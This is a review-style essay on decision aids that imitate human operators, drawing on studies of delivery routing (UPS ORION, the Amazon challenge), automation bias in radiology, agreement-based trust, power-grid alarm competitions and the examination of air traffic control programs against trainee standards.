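If operators accept advice because it fits their idea of how they work, designers might do better to use rules that operators have described than records of what they did. But if operators prefer familiar advice because they can check it faster, the records should be more useful, since practice makes checking fast. Researchers who replay recorded solutions in an experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations unless they also ask operators which solutions they recognise as typical of themselves.

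### Why couriers leave the shortest route

Delivery drivers often depart from the route that a computer or planner gives them. Li and Phillips found that crews at a large soft drink company were more likely to depart from the planned order, and to lengthen the route, when they had more customers to visit. *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) reports that 75 per cent of deliveries in that study did not follow the prescribed order. One early change can put many later stops out of order, so the remaining 25 per cent may understate how often drivers accepted the plan.

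*Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, a 2023 paper on learning from drivers, attributes such departures partly to knowledge that is hard to model. For example, Holland et al. (2017) report in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* that drivers at the American delivery company UPS knew to avoid a school when its pupils were leaving.

Some departures may be poor choices. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul analysed 54,390 routes from Shanghai, each with 3 to 19 stops. At every stop, they computed the fastest way to complete the remaining deliveries. Couriers went to the first stop on that route 47 per cent of the time. They strongly favoured nearby stops, even when going farther first would have shortened the whole trip.

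The researchers call this figure "adherence", but they did not know what navigation tools the couriers had, and the couriers never saw the computed routes. It therefore measures agreement between two independent choices, which also depends on the number of options. With two parcels left, couriers matched the computer 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a random choice. With 14 left, they matched it less than 30 per cent of the time, but a random choice would do so only 7 per cent of the time.

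The couriers' routes had a median predicted time 54 per cent longer than the computed ones. This probably overstates the time lost, because the model that predicted travel times was imperfect, and a program searching for the fastest route tends to pick journeys whose times the model has underestimated. Still, the result is a warning to designers who assume, as Donnot and colleagues did for grid dispatchers, that past decisions were efficient.

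### Learning to plan like the planners

Software can learn to reproduce much of a human route plan. Canoy, Bucarey and colleagues (2021), in *Learn-n-Route*, used 201 daily plans from a small transport company. They had noticed that planners usually alter what routing software gives them, or adapt an old plan that worked. Their method turns these old plans into costs that ordinary routing software can use:

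1. Count how often a vehicle went directly from stop *i* to stop *j* in past plans, giving recent plans more weight.
2. Divide by the total for all journeys from *i* to get the probability *p* of that link.
3. Calculate a second probability, *d*, which is higher for shorter links.
4. Combine the two and give each link the cost

$$\text{cost} = -\ln\big(\beta p + (1-\beta)d\big).$$

5. Find the plan with the lowest total cost that also respects the vehicles' capacity.

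The weight β works like the balancing factor that Guleria and colleagues used for air traffic advice. The software uses only distance when β is zero and only past plans when β is one. The researchers compared the results with what planners did on later days.

| Plan | Planners' links missing from the plan | Stops placed on a different route | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only (β = 0) | 73.8% | 43.7% | 395 km |
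| Mixed (β = 0.2) | 22.5% | 19.7% | 413 km |
| Past plans only (β = 1) | 19.5% | 17.0% | 421 km |
| Planners' own | – | – | 412 km |

A day with 35 stops and nine vehicles has 44 links, counting journeys to and from the depot. At these rates, a planner restoring their usual plan would have to replace about 32 links in the distance-only version and about 10 in the mixed one. Fewer corrections would be a practical benefit even if planners' opinion of the software stayed the same.

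A weight of 0.2 has such a large effect because it limits the penalty on any link that planners habitually use. If they chose a link half the time, its penalty cannot exceed −ln(0.2 × 0.5), or 2.3, however long the link is. If the penalty depended on distance alone, it would keep rising with the link's length.

The planners' routes were only about 4 per cent longer than the distance-only routes, although the two sets shared barely a quarter of their links. The true difference in length may be somewhat larger, because the program that minimised distance stopped once it was within 5 per cent of the shortest possible distance. Even so, many different plans can be almost equally short, so software can often follow familiar patterns without adding much distance.

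The close match is also less surprising because the most accurate version relied heavily on last week's plan, much as the planners did. It learned separately for each day of the week and gave the latest plan about 70 per cent of the weight. Canoy and colleagues expect capturing preferences to lead to wider acceptance of routing software, but they did not ask planners to use the results.

#### The Amazon challenge

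In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a competition to predict the routes of experienced delivery drivers. The organisers supplied 6,112 routes for training and 3,072 for testing. They scored each predicted route on how far its order of stops differed from the driver's and how much editing it would take to turn one into the other, with zero for a perfect match.

*Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that learned the order in which drivers visit zones, each containing a few stops, then used a conventional optimiser to arrange the stops within each zone. The program scored 0.0374, comparable with the top three teams.

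*An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (Holani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) later used the same data to learn rules that people can read. The main rule is that drivers finish one group of neighbouring zones before starting another. The program gives a reward for following this rule and learns the size of the reward from past routes.

| Model | Score (lower is closer) |
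|---|---|
| Distance only | 0.0633 |
| Learned costs of travel between zones | 0.0571 |
| Grouping rules | 0.0573 |
| Grouping rules and learned costs | 0.0533 |

Without the rules, the predicted routes crossed between small groups of zones 11 to 18 per cent more often than the drivers did. With the rules, they crossed 2 to 6 per cent less often. The readable model is less accurate than the one from Wu and colleagues, but a driver could see why it recommends finishing one neighbourhood first. It could therefore offer both familiarity and an explanation, which most of the air traffic experiments tested separately.

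The competition scored predictions only on how closely they resembled routes that drivers had already completed. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) criticises it for leaving out the cost of the route, which delivery companies try to minimise. The scores also do not measure whether drivers would accept the predictions. A driver might welcome a prediction with a poor score or reject one that differed from the usual route at a single important stop.

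### From the laboratory to the road

The first version of ORION, UPS's route optimiser, promised savings in laboratory tests, but a team that followed its routes by car for several months concluded that delivery drivers could not use them. UPS halted testing and gave the developers 12 months to prove the idea or close the project.

The routes changed too much from day to day and ignored how workers had loaded the van, so drivers would have lost time searching for parcels. Some businesses would have received deliveries near the end of the day, when they expected the driver to collect parcels. The maps were also inaccurate. These were mostly faults in the advice, and a laboratory test using the same maps and assumptions could not reveal them.

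The developers then tied the optimiser to existing practice. UPS already had a "base route" for each driver, a standard order that drivers adapted to the day's deliveries. The developers used the delivery history to find the range of positions each customer usually held in that order. If a customer had been between third and tenth, the optimiser could place that customer anywhere in that range, but a route was penalised for going outside it. Holland et al. write that this brought the routes closer to drivers' experience and made it easier for drivers to adjust.

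By 2016 UPS expected 55,000 drivers to be using ORION. Its success supports a compromise between copying and optimising, but does not show how much the familiar order contributed, because the developers also corrected the maps, discouraged left turns on busy streets and gave each driver two demonstration rides. Drivers then had to follow the optimised routes, which partly explains their compliance.

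BSR's *Looking Under the Hood* (2016), a case study based on interviews with UPS staff, attributes the early failure to developers sticking too closely to the company's established rules. This is hard to reconcile with Holland et al.'s account, in which the first routes departed too far from established practice. In both accounts, the routes became usable after the developers studied what good drivers did.

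UPS tracked the percentage of time that drivers followed ORION's routes. BSR does not give the figure, but it reports that performance fell significantly at some sites after the deployment team left. Managers there were still comparing drivers with their own past results instead of with the best available route. A trial that ended while the team was present would not have shown this decline.

BSR also describes an approach similar to Westin's proposal to start with familiar advice and change it gradually. At first, the ORION team took care to make every part of the system easy for drivers to understand. As drivers came to trust its recommendations, the team added more efficient but less intuitive ones. This is encouraging, but the case study gives no measurements of trust or acceptance before and after the change.

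Better evidence comes from a field experiment by Kawaguchi, which Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul summarise. Workers who managed the products in vending machines often ignored an algorithm's recommendations, and their results were no worse for it. They followed the recommendations more often when the algorithm took their beliefs into account. This supports the second premise in real work, although the algorithm used the workers' beliefs rather than a record of their past actions.

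### Acceptance when the outcome is real

People may judge advice differently when their choice has real consequences. In a study, a doctor comparing two radiotherapy plans for a past patient knows that nobody will receive the chosen plan. When a patient is waiting for treatment, a poor choice could cause harm, and the doctor would be responsible. The doctor might then reject an unfamiliar plan that seemed acceptable in the study, or examine it more carefully and find that it is better.

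The acceptance rates from Shannon are therefore poor predictors of what controllers would do with live traffic. The gap between 75.0 per cent for their own solutions and 56.6 per cent for their colleagues' might carry over better, but only if real responsibility affects both rates similarly. If that responsibility made controllers reject a fifth of the advisories they would have accepted in the simulator, the rates would fall to 60.0 and 45.3 per cent, and the gap would shrink from 18.4 points to 14.7. If controllers became stricter only about unfamiliar advice, the gap would grow.

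Researchers could measure this without putting anyone at risk. An aid could run silently beside working controllers and record how often its advice matched what they did. The same controllers could then receive the advice in a simulator, and later at work, starting with conflicts that leave plenty of time to reject the advice. The silent stage would measure only agreement, as in Shanghai, but it would show how much of the later acceptance came from advice to do what controllers would have done anyway.

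### How far the findings carry over to control rooms

Driving and delivery differ from air traffic control in ways that affect how much familiarity should matter.

| | Automated car | Delivery route | Air traffic conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to judge the advice | The passenger mostly judges after the car has acted | A planner may have hours, but a driver leaves as soon as the van is loaded | Seconds to a few minutes |
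| Result of a bad choice | Discomfort or a crash, though neither in a simulator | Usually extra distance or a late parcel | At worst, a collision |
| Whether a best answer exists | Many safe styles, with the choice depending on comfort | A program can compare routes once somebody has stated the costs | Several safe solutions, with no agreed ranking |

The driving study could not test whether familiar advice matters more under time pressure, because passengers only had to give an opinion. UPS drivers face some pressure, as the company calculated that one wasted minute per driver per day would cost it $15 million a year. But a driver who dislikes the next stop can usually choose another without danger, while a controller who spends too long considering an advisory may lose the chance to use a different solution.

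Higher stakes could either strengthen or weaken controllers' preference for familiar methods. Controllers may prefer a method they have used safely many times, or they may check advice more carefully and so depend less on recognising it. Neither the driving study nor the route studies can settle this, because no participant risked a serious accident by accepting the advice.

When the best answer can be measured, designers have another way to persuade people. UPS built a game in which managers tried to beat the optimiser's routes and saw the cost of each choice. Air traffic controllers would find such a game less convincing, because they could object that a shorter path needs more monitoring or is unfair to one flight. Grid dispatchers fall in between, because a simulator can rank switching actions by line loading but not by everything else that matters to them.

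## Whether accepted advice is good advice

The fifth premise, that greater acceptance makes a system run better, holds only if operators can still tell good advice from bad. Experiments show that even very experienced doctors often follow wrong advice from an aid. An aid that copies operators may make this worse, because people can mistake its agreement with them for competence, and it cannot point out mistakes that it shares.

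### Professionals who follow wrong advice

Operators with automation bias accept an aid's advice without thinking for themselves, and may disregard information that contradicts it. A related problem is complacency, where an operator who has seen an aid work well for months checks it less carefully and so may never notice such information.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. With each image they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

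| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares wrong advice with right advice rather than no advice, so the drop combines the harm from bad suggestions with the help from good ones. The imaginary product was also wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, and a more reliable one might mislead people more or less often.

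An aid can mislead people and still improve their decisions on average. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 after incorrect feedback. Students lost 9.6 points after incorrect feedback. If the overall figures held for an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time, average accuracy would rise by

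$$0.9 \times 13.4 - 0.1 \times 4.8 \approx 11.6 \text{ points}.$$

This supports the fifth premise as long as all mistakes do about the same damage. The benefit would disappear if each mistake the aid caused did 25 times as much damage as each mistake it prevented. That ratio is implausible for most X-rays but less so on a grid, where most good advice saves a little money and one bad switching action could start a chain of trips.

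*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone. The paper also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect, so designers cannot rely on explanations to protect operators from a faulty aid.

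### Agreement as a sign of competence

Operators can best learn how far to trust an aid by seeing whether its advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people discussed reasoning questions with a language model that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow a consistently helpful model 67 per cent of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded participants 48 per cent of the time and the helpful one 38 per cent.

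Dispatchers and controllers get only partial feedback, so they may judge an aid by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021) tested this in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* with people recruited online, who predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. Participants made each prediction themselves, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer.

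In the first experiment, 301 people began with 20 questions on which most people feel confident. The researchers gave each person one of three models, all correct on 70 per cent of these questions. One model matched the majority's answer 40 per cent of the time, another 70 per cent and the third 100 per cent. Nobody learned which answers were right. Participants then answered ten harder questions, on which all three models made identical predictions.

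People who had used the most agreeable model were more likely to switch to its answer on the harder questions than people who had used the least agreeable one. The difference was about half a standard deviation. They also rated the agreeable model as more accurate, reliable and understandable. They were more willing to follow it whether its predictions were right or wrong.

Telling people how accurate a model has been may keep them from judging it by how often it agrees with them. In their second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 new participants that the model had been either 50 or 80 per cent accurate on the first 20 questions. Participants' reliance then depended on that accuracy, and their earlier agreement with the model no longer had a significant effect. A company could likewise show operators an aid's record. The record would have to show whether the recommended actions worked, because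 a record of how often they matched operators' decisions would only measure agreement.

A follow-up study, *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022), mostly failed to find the effect. In it, 493 people predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. The researchers set the algorithm to agree with each person on nine, five or one of ten difficult cases. More agreement did not consistently lead people to rely on the algorithm more. Without feedback, people relied on it somewhat more after five agreements than after one, but nine agreements brought no further increase.

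Differences between the two studies may explain this. Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on cases where people were unsure, and agreement is weaker evidence of an algorithm's competence when people doubt their own answers. They also told everyone at the start that the algorithm's probability estimates were well calibrated, meaning that events it rated 70 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time. Participants therefore had some information about the algorithm's quality, as in Lu and Yin's second experiment.

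In the follow-up, more frequent agreement with the algorithm did have one clear effect, making participants who received no feedback more confident in their own predictions. This could be a problem with an imitative aid even if operators never rely on it more, because a controller who has made a mistake and then sees the aid recommend the same thing has less reason to look again.

Both studies used members of the public, and neither used an aid trained on the participant's own decisions. Westin nevertheless raises the same concern about controllers, warning that aids built to match their users can influence acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform. He treats this as an ethical question for designers. People who trust an aid because it resembles them may keep trusting it after its performance declines, for instance when its training data go out of date.

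### What a second opinion is worth

An aid can become more acceptable and less useful at the same time. Suppose an operator makes 100 decisions, each between two options, and gets 10 wrong. An aid advises on every case and also gets 10 wrong. Its value as a second opinion depends on whether its errors fall in the same cases as the operator's.

Suppose an operator and an aid each get 10 of 100 cases wrong. If their errors are independent, the aid will be right in about nine of the cases the operator got wrong, and wrong in about nine that the operator got right. They will therefore disagree in about 18 cases, and those disagreements will draw attention to about nine of the operator's 10 errors. An exact copy of the operator never disagrees, so it draws attention to none. A copy that shares eight of the errors disagrees in four cases and draws attention to two errors.

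A disagreement does not show who is right. Because both make 10 errors, the aid is right in half of the disagreements. The operator benefits only by looking again and settling more than half of them correctly. If *c* is the number of shared errors and *q* is the fraction of disagreements the operator settles correctly, the aid removes

$$(10-c)(2q-1)$$

errors. The first factor is the number of operator errors that the aid reveals. The second is the net gain from reconsidering, since the operator corrects some mistakes but also abandons some good decisions. The table assumes that the operator settles 80 per cent of disagreements correctly and accepts all advice that matches the original decision.

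| Aid | Disagreements | Operator errors revealed | Advisories accepted | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18 | 9 | 91 | 4.6 |
| Copy sharing eight errors | 4 | 2 | 98 | 8.8 |
| Exact copy | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With the exact copy, acceptance rises from 91 to 100 per cent, but the number of errors more than doubles. The exact copy does no harm, but it prevents no mistakes either, and anyone who judged the aids by acceptance would choose it.

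The independent aid also has drawbacks. It interrupts the operator 18 times, and in half of those cases the operator's decision was sound. An operator who is too busy to look again and settles disagreements at random gains nothing from the aid. Neither does an operator with complete automation bias, who always accepts the aid's advice and so replaces the original 10 errors with the aid's 10. If the operator settles fewer than 50 per cent of disagreements correctly, the independent aid does more damage than either copy.

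Independent errors are also rare, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), an image-recognition study, found that people working without help did only about as well as chance on the uncertain images that the model got wrong. A power-grid optimiser may use the same faulty forecast as the dispatcher, and then both will miss the same overload. An optimiser will therefore probably fall between the independent aid and the copies, as would an aid that balances the operator's usual solution against the most efficient one.

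#### Testing aids with human errors

Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested how people respond to aids whose errors resemble or differ from their own. They first asked 305 people questions about strangers' ages, reoffending and dating preferences, to learn which ones people usually get wrong. They then built equally accurate aids. One kind erred only on the questions people found hardest, and another only on the easiest. Another 596 people answered 50 questions with an aid, giving their own answer before seeing its advice. They received feedback on the first 25.

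| | Aid with human-like errors | Aid with opposite errors |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that contradicted the person's first answer | 26% | 57% |
| Share of contradicting advice that people took | 43% | 26% |
| Share taken when that advice was right (estimate) | 47% | 36% |
| Share taken when that advice was wrong (estimate) | 34% | 12% |
| Answers changed to match the aid, as a share of all answers | 11% | 15% |

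According to estimates from the study's statistical model, similarity made people more willing to take both right and wrong advice, but especially wrong advice. This is understandable, since people can see an aid's mistakes on easy questions, but its wrong answers to hard questions look plausible.

Participants considered the human-like aids more useful, accurate and predictable, although all the aids they compared were equally accurate. They did so despite feedback on the first 25 questions, so telling people which answers were right may not always stop them from favoring human-like aids. But the aids with opposite errors improved people's accuracy slightly more, because they contradicted people much more often.

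The experiment exaggerates the choice facing designers. No company would deploy an optimiser that failed only on easy cases, and the participants were not experts. But the result supports both sides of the argument about imitation. Users are more likely to accept contradicting advice when it comes from a similar aid, as the designers of such aids expect, but these aids also give users fewer chances to correct a mistake.

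### When a copy is better than the person

A good argument for imitation is that a model of a person's judgements can be more accurate than the person, because people apply their own methods inconsistently. Goldberg demonstrated this in 1970 with 29 clinical psychologists who used personality tests to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients. He fitted a simple formula to each psychologist's judgements. On average, the psychologists' judgements correlated with the true diagnoses at 0.28, and the formulas' predictions at 0.31. In a 2008 meta-analysis of 249 judgement tasks from 86 articles, Karelaia and Hogarth found that such models generally do better than the people they copy.

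The formula improves on the psychologist because it applies the same rule every time, whereas a psychologist who is tired or loses their place may weigh the same test score differently. Suppose that six of the operator's 10 errors in the earlier example were slips of this kind, and that the other four came from a mistaken rule, such as overestimating how much current a certain line can carry. A model that learned the operator's rules without the slips would make only those four errors, and it would be right all six times it disagreed with the operator.

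This is the best case for imitation. The operator would probably recognise the advice as his or her normal practice, and the advice would also correct a mistake. A controller at the end of a night shift might benefit greatly from such an aid. But the model would repeat all four errors that came from the mistaken rule, and in those cases its agreement would falsely reassure the operator.

Consistency can even add errors in unusual cases. Suppose the operator is wrong in 5 per cent of 90 routine cases and 55 per cent of 10 unusual ones, which again makes 10 errors in total (4.5 + 5.5). A model that always makes the operator's usual choice gets every routine case right and every unusual case wrong, so it also makes 10 errors. It avoids the operator's 4.5 routine errors but adds 4.5 in the unusual cases, where the operator was sometimes right.

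Pooling several operators' decisions can correct some mistaken rules as well as slips. If one dispatcher in ten misjudges a line, a group model will usually follow the other nine. Pooling will not help if all ten learned the same mistake in training.

Much of the inconsistency among controllers, such as in the direction or angle of a turn, may not be error. If two turns are equally safe, a model that always recommends the same one makes the advice more predictable without making it better.

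Goldberg's data also show that a formula copying experts can be less accurate than one fitted to outcomes. Dawes reported in 1979 that a formula fitted to the patients' true diagnoses reached a correlation of 0.46. This was 0.18 higher than the psychologists' own correlation, compared with a gain of 0.03 for the formula fitted to their judgements. Designers can fit a formula to outcomes only if they can measure them, which is easier for line loadings on a grid than for the quality of an air traffic solution.

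### Old practice on a changed system

A rule that was right when operators learned it can become a shared mistake after the system changes. The archive that Donnot and colleagues used ended in August 2016. Suppose dispatchers in those years relieved line A by rearranging a nearby substation so that more current flowed through line B, and a new wind farm has since used up line B's spare capacity. The model would still suggest the same rearrangement, and many dispatchers would agree with it.

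In the French scheme, the simulator would reject the action because it overloads line B. This prevents the harm but does not provide a remedy. The best solution might now be to rearrange a substation that nobody had reason to rearrange before 2016, and a model trained on the old records would have no examples of that. Regular retraining helps only after dispatchers have found the new remedy themselves.

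Records also contain few emergencies, because good operators avoid them. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* notes a similar weakness in cars that learn from human drivers, whose demonstrations may not cover rare but critical situations such as recovering from a mistake. An optimiser depends on a correct and current description of the system rather than on such examples.

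### Aids that warn when they may fail

An aid could reduce automation bias by warning operators when it might be wrong. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 competition that asked entrants to build such warnings into programs that ran a simulated power grid. Each program controlled the grid by itself but could send an alarm to an imaginary operator when it predicted that it would fail. The alarm indicated which of three regions the trouble would start in.

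The organisers limited the alarms, since a program that warned constantly would be useless. Each program had an attention budget of at most three units. An alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day. A program that had used up its budget could not send another alarm until enough of the budget had recovered.

An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, because a later one would leave the operator no time to study the problem and an earlier one would be too vague. Alarms scored highest at 35 minutes, and naming the wrong region cut the score by a third. Programs received 100 points for avoiding a blackout and lost 200 for a blackout without a valid warning. Alarms made up 30 per cent of the final score, and the cost of running the grid the rest.

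The two best programs each completed 16 of the 24 test weeks without a blackout. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four. Both often named the wrong region. Marot and colleagues conclude that the programs were not yet trustworthy enough.

A further test suggests that good warnings may be harder to produce for an aid that solves more problems, because its remaining failures are harder to predict. The researchers added the same simple alarm rule to a program that took no action and to one that searched for remedies. When the rule also simulated the loss of vulnerable lines, the passive program gave valid warnings in 21 of 24 scenarios and the active one in only 13. An overload almost always leads to failure if nobody acts, so the passive program's failures were easy to predict. The active program solved many overloads, so the alarms for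 those were unnecessary.

The competition measured whether programs could produce timely warnings. No human operators took part, so it did not test whether people would respond well to them. Other research gives mixed evidence on that question. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, a model passed uncertain images to people. Their accuracy fell below chance when they saw a wrong prediction from the model, but stayed at about chance when they were told only that the model had passed the image on. An aid may therefore do less harm by withholding uncertain predictions than by showing them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) also found that withholding uncertain predictions helped overall, but people missed more of the problems they were looking for.

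Confidence warnings have a weakness in an aid that copies people, because an imitation model's probabilities estimate how likely an operator is to take an action, not how likely the action is to work. If dispatchers have handled an overload in the same mistaken way for years, the model may give that action a probability of 95 per cent. Where dispatchers disagreed, it would give each of their solutions a lower probability, even if all of them were good. Warnings about shared mistakes have to come from another source, such as a simulator that estimates the consequences of the action.

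### Testing operators with wrong advice

A company can measure automation bias directly by mixing wrong advice into training exercises, as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammograms. This is much quicker than waiting for the aid to make real mistakes. If an aid is wrong once in 100 advisories, an operator would need about 1,200 advisories to see 12 errors, whereas the radiologists saw 12 in 40. The exercises belong in a simulator, where nobody can carry out the bad advice on a live system.

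Results from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that people catch an absurd recommendation much more easily than one that resembles a common human mistake. An operator could therefore pass a test full of obvious errors and still miss the kind that an imitative aid is most likely to make. A better test would include past decisions that seemed reasonable to operators at the time but turned out badly.

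The mammography experiment shows that planted errors can reveal the bias, but it did not test whether learning about those errors afterwards corrects it. Operators who learn that they accepted bad advice might become more careful. They might also become careful only in exercises, or come to distrust an aid that is usually right. A fair test would measure both over-reliance and under-reliance some months later.

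### Examining an aid as if it were a trainee

Experts can also assess the quality of advice separately from its acceptance by holding the aid to the standards they apply to people. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has done this with programs that control simulated traffic. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the five-month basic course that NATS gives trainee controllers, which follows the British regulator's requirements.

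The programs could practise on about 30 exercises but, like human trainees, did not see the examination in advance. Each then controlled traffic in three half-hour simulations. Instructors watched, graded the program on safety, controlling technique, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, and wrote a report explaining the grades. A certified assessor used the reports to decide whether each skill was satisfactory.

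One program, Hawk, follows rules that its developers drew from expert interviews and training materials. The other, Falcon, is an optimiser that repeatedly adjusts the planned routes and altitudes of all the aircraft. Neither program advises a controller, but designers of decision aids must choose between the same two approaches.

| Program and date of examination | Skills judged satisfactory | Skills judged unsatisfactory |
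|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling technique and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling technique, planning and coordination | Safety |

Falcon failed on safety although no aircraft came closer than the required separation, so a count of conflicts would have missed the problem. The course teaches controllers to give instructions that keep aircraft safe even if nobody intervenes again. For example, a controller may clear an aircraft to climb only to a level 1,000 feet below a crossing aircraft. A program that predicts a safe gap and relies on both pilots flying exactly as expected can avoid every conflict in a simulation and still fail this standard.

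In the January runs, Hawk scored higher than Falcon for controlling technique, partly because instructors recognised its methods. They still judged Hawk unsafe, both then and in August. Familiar technique did not stop experts from finding faults when their task was to look for them. This result is more encouraging than those of the experiments on agreement, but instructors watching a half-hour run have more time to be critical than a controller with 15 seconds to answer an advisory.

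The instructors' reports also helped the developers improve Hawk by showing what to change, which an acceptance rate could not have done. After the January examination, the assessor wrote that Hawk's plans did not always take the wider situation into account. The developers changed the program to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and its planning was satisfactory in August.

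Carvell and colleagues checked whether instructors agreed with each other as much when grading machines as when grading people. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, some performed by human trainees and others by programs. Their rankings correlated at 0.59 on average, and agreement did not differ noticeably between human and machine runs. That is moderate agreement, so a single instructor's opinion would not be enough to judge a run.

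Like imitation, the examination relies on accepted methods. Instructors judge by the methods they teach, so they could mark down a good solution that no controller would use, or overlook a fault in the accepted method. The examination also tests the program without a controller. To find out whether a decision aid improves control, an assessor would have to test the same controllers with and without it, in exercises where some of the advice is wrong.
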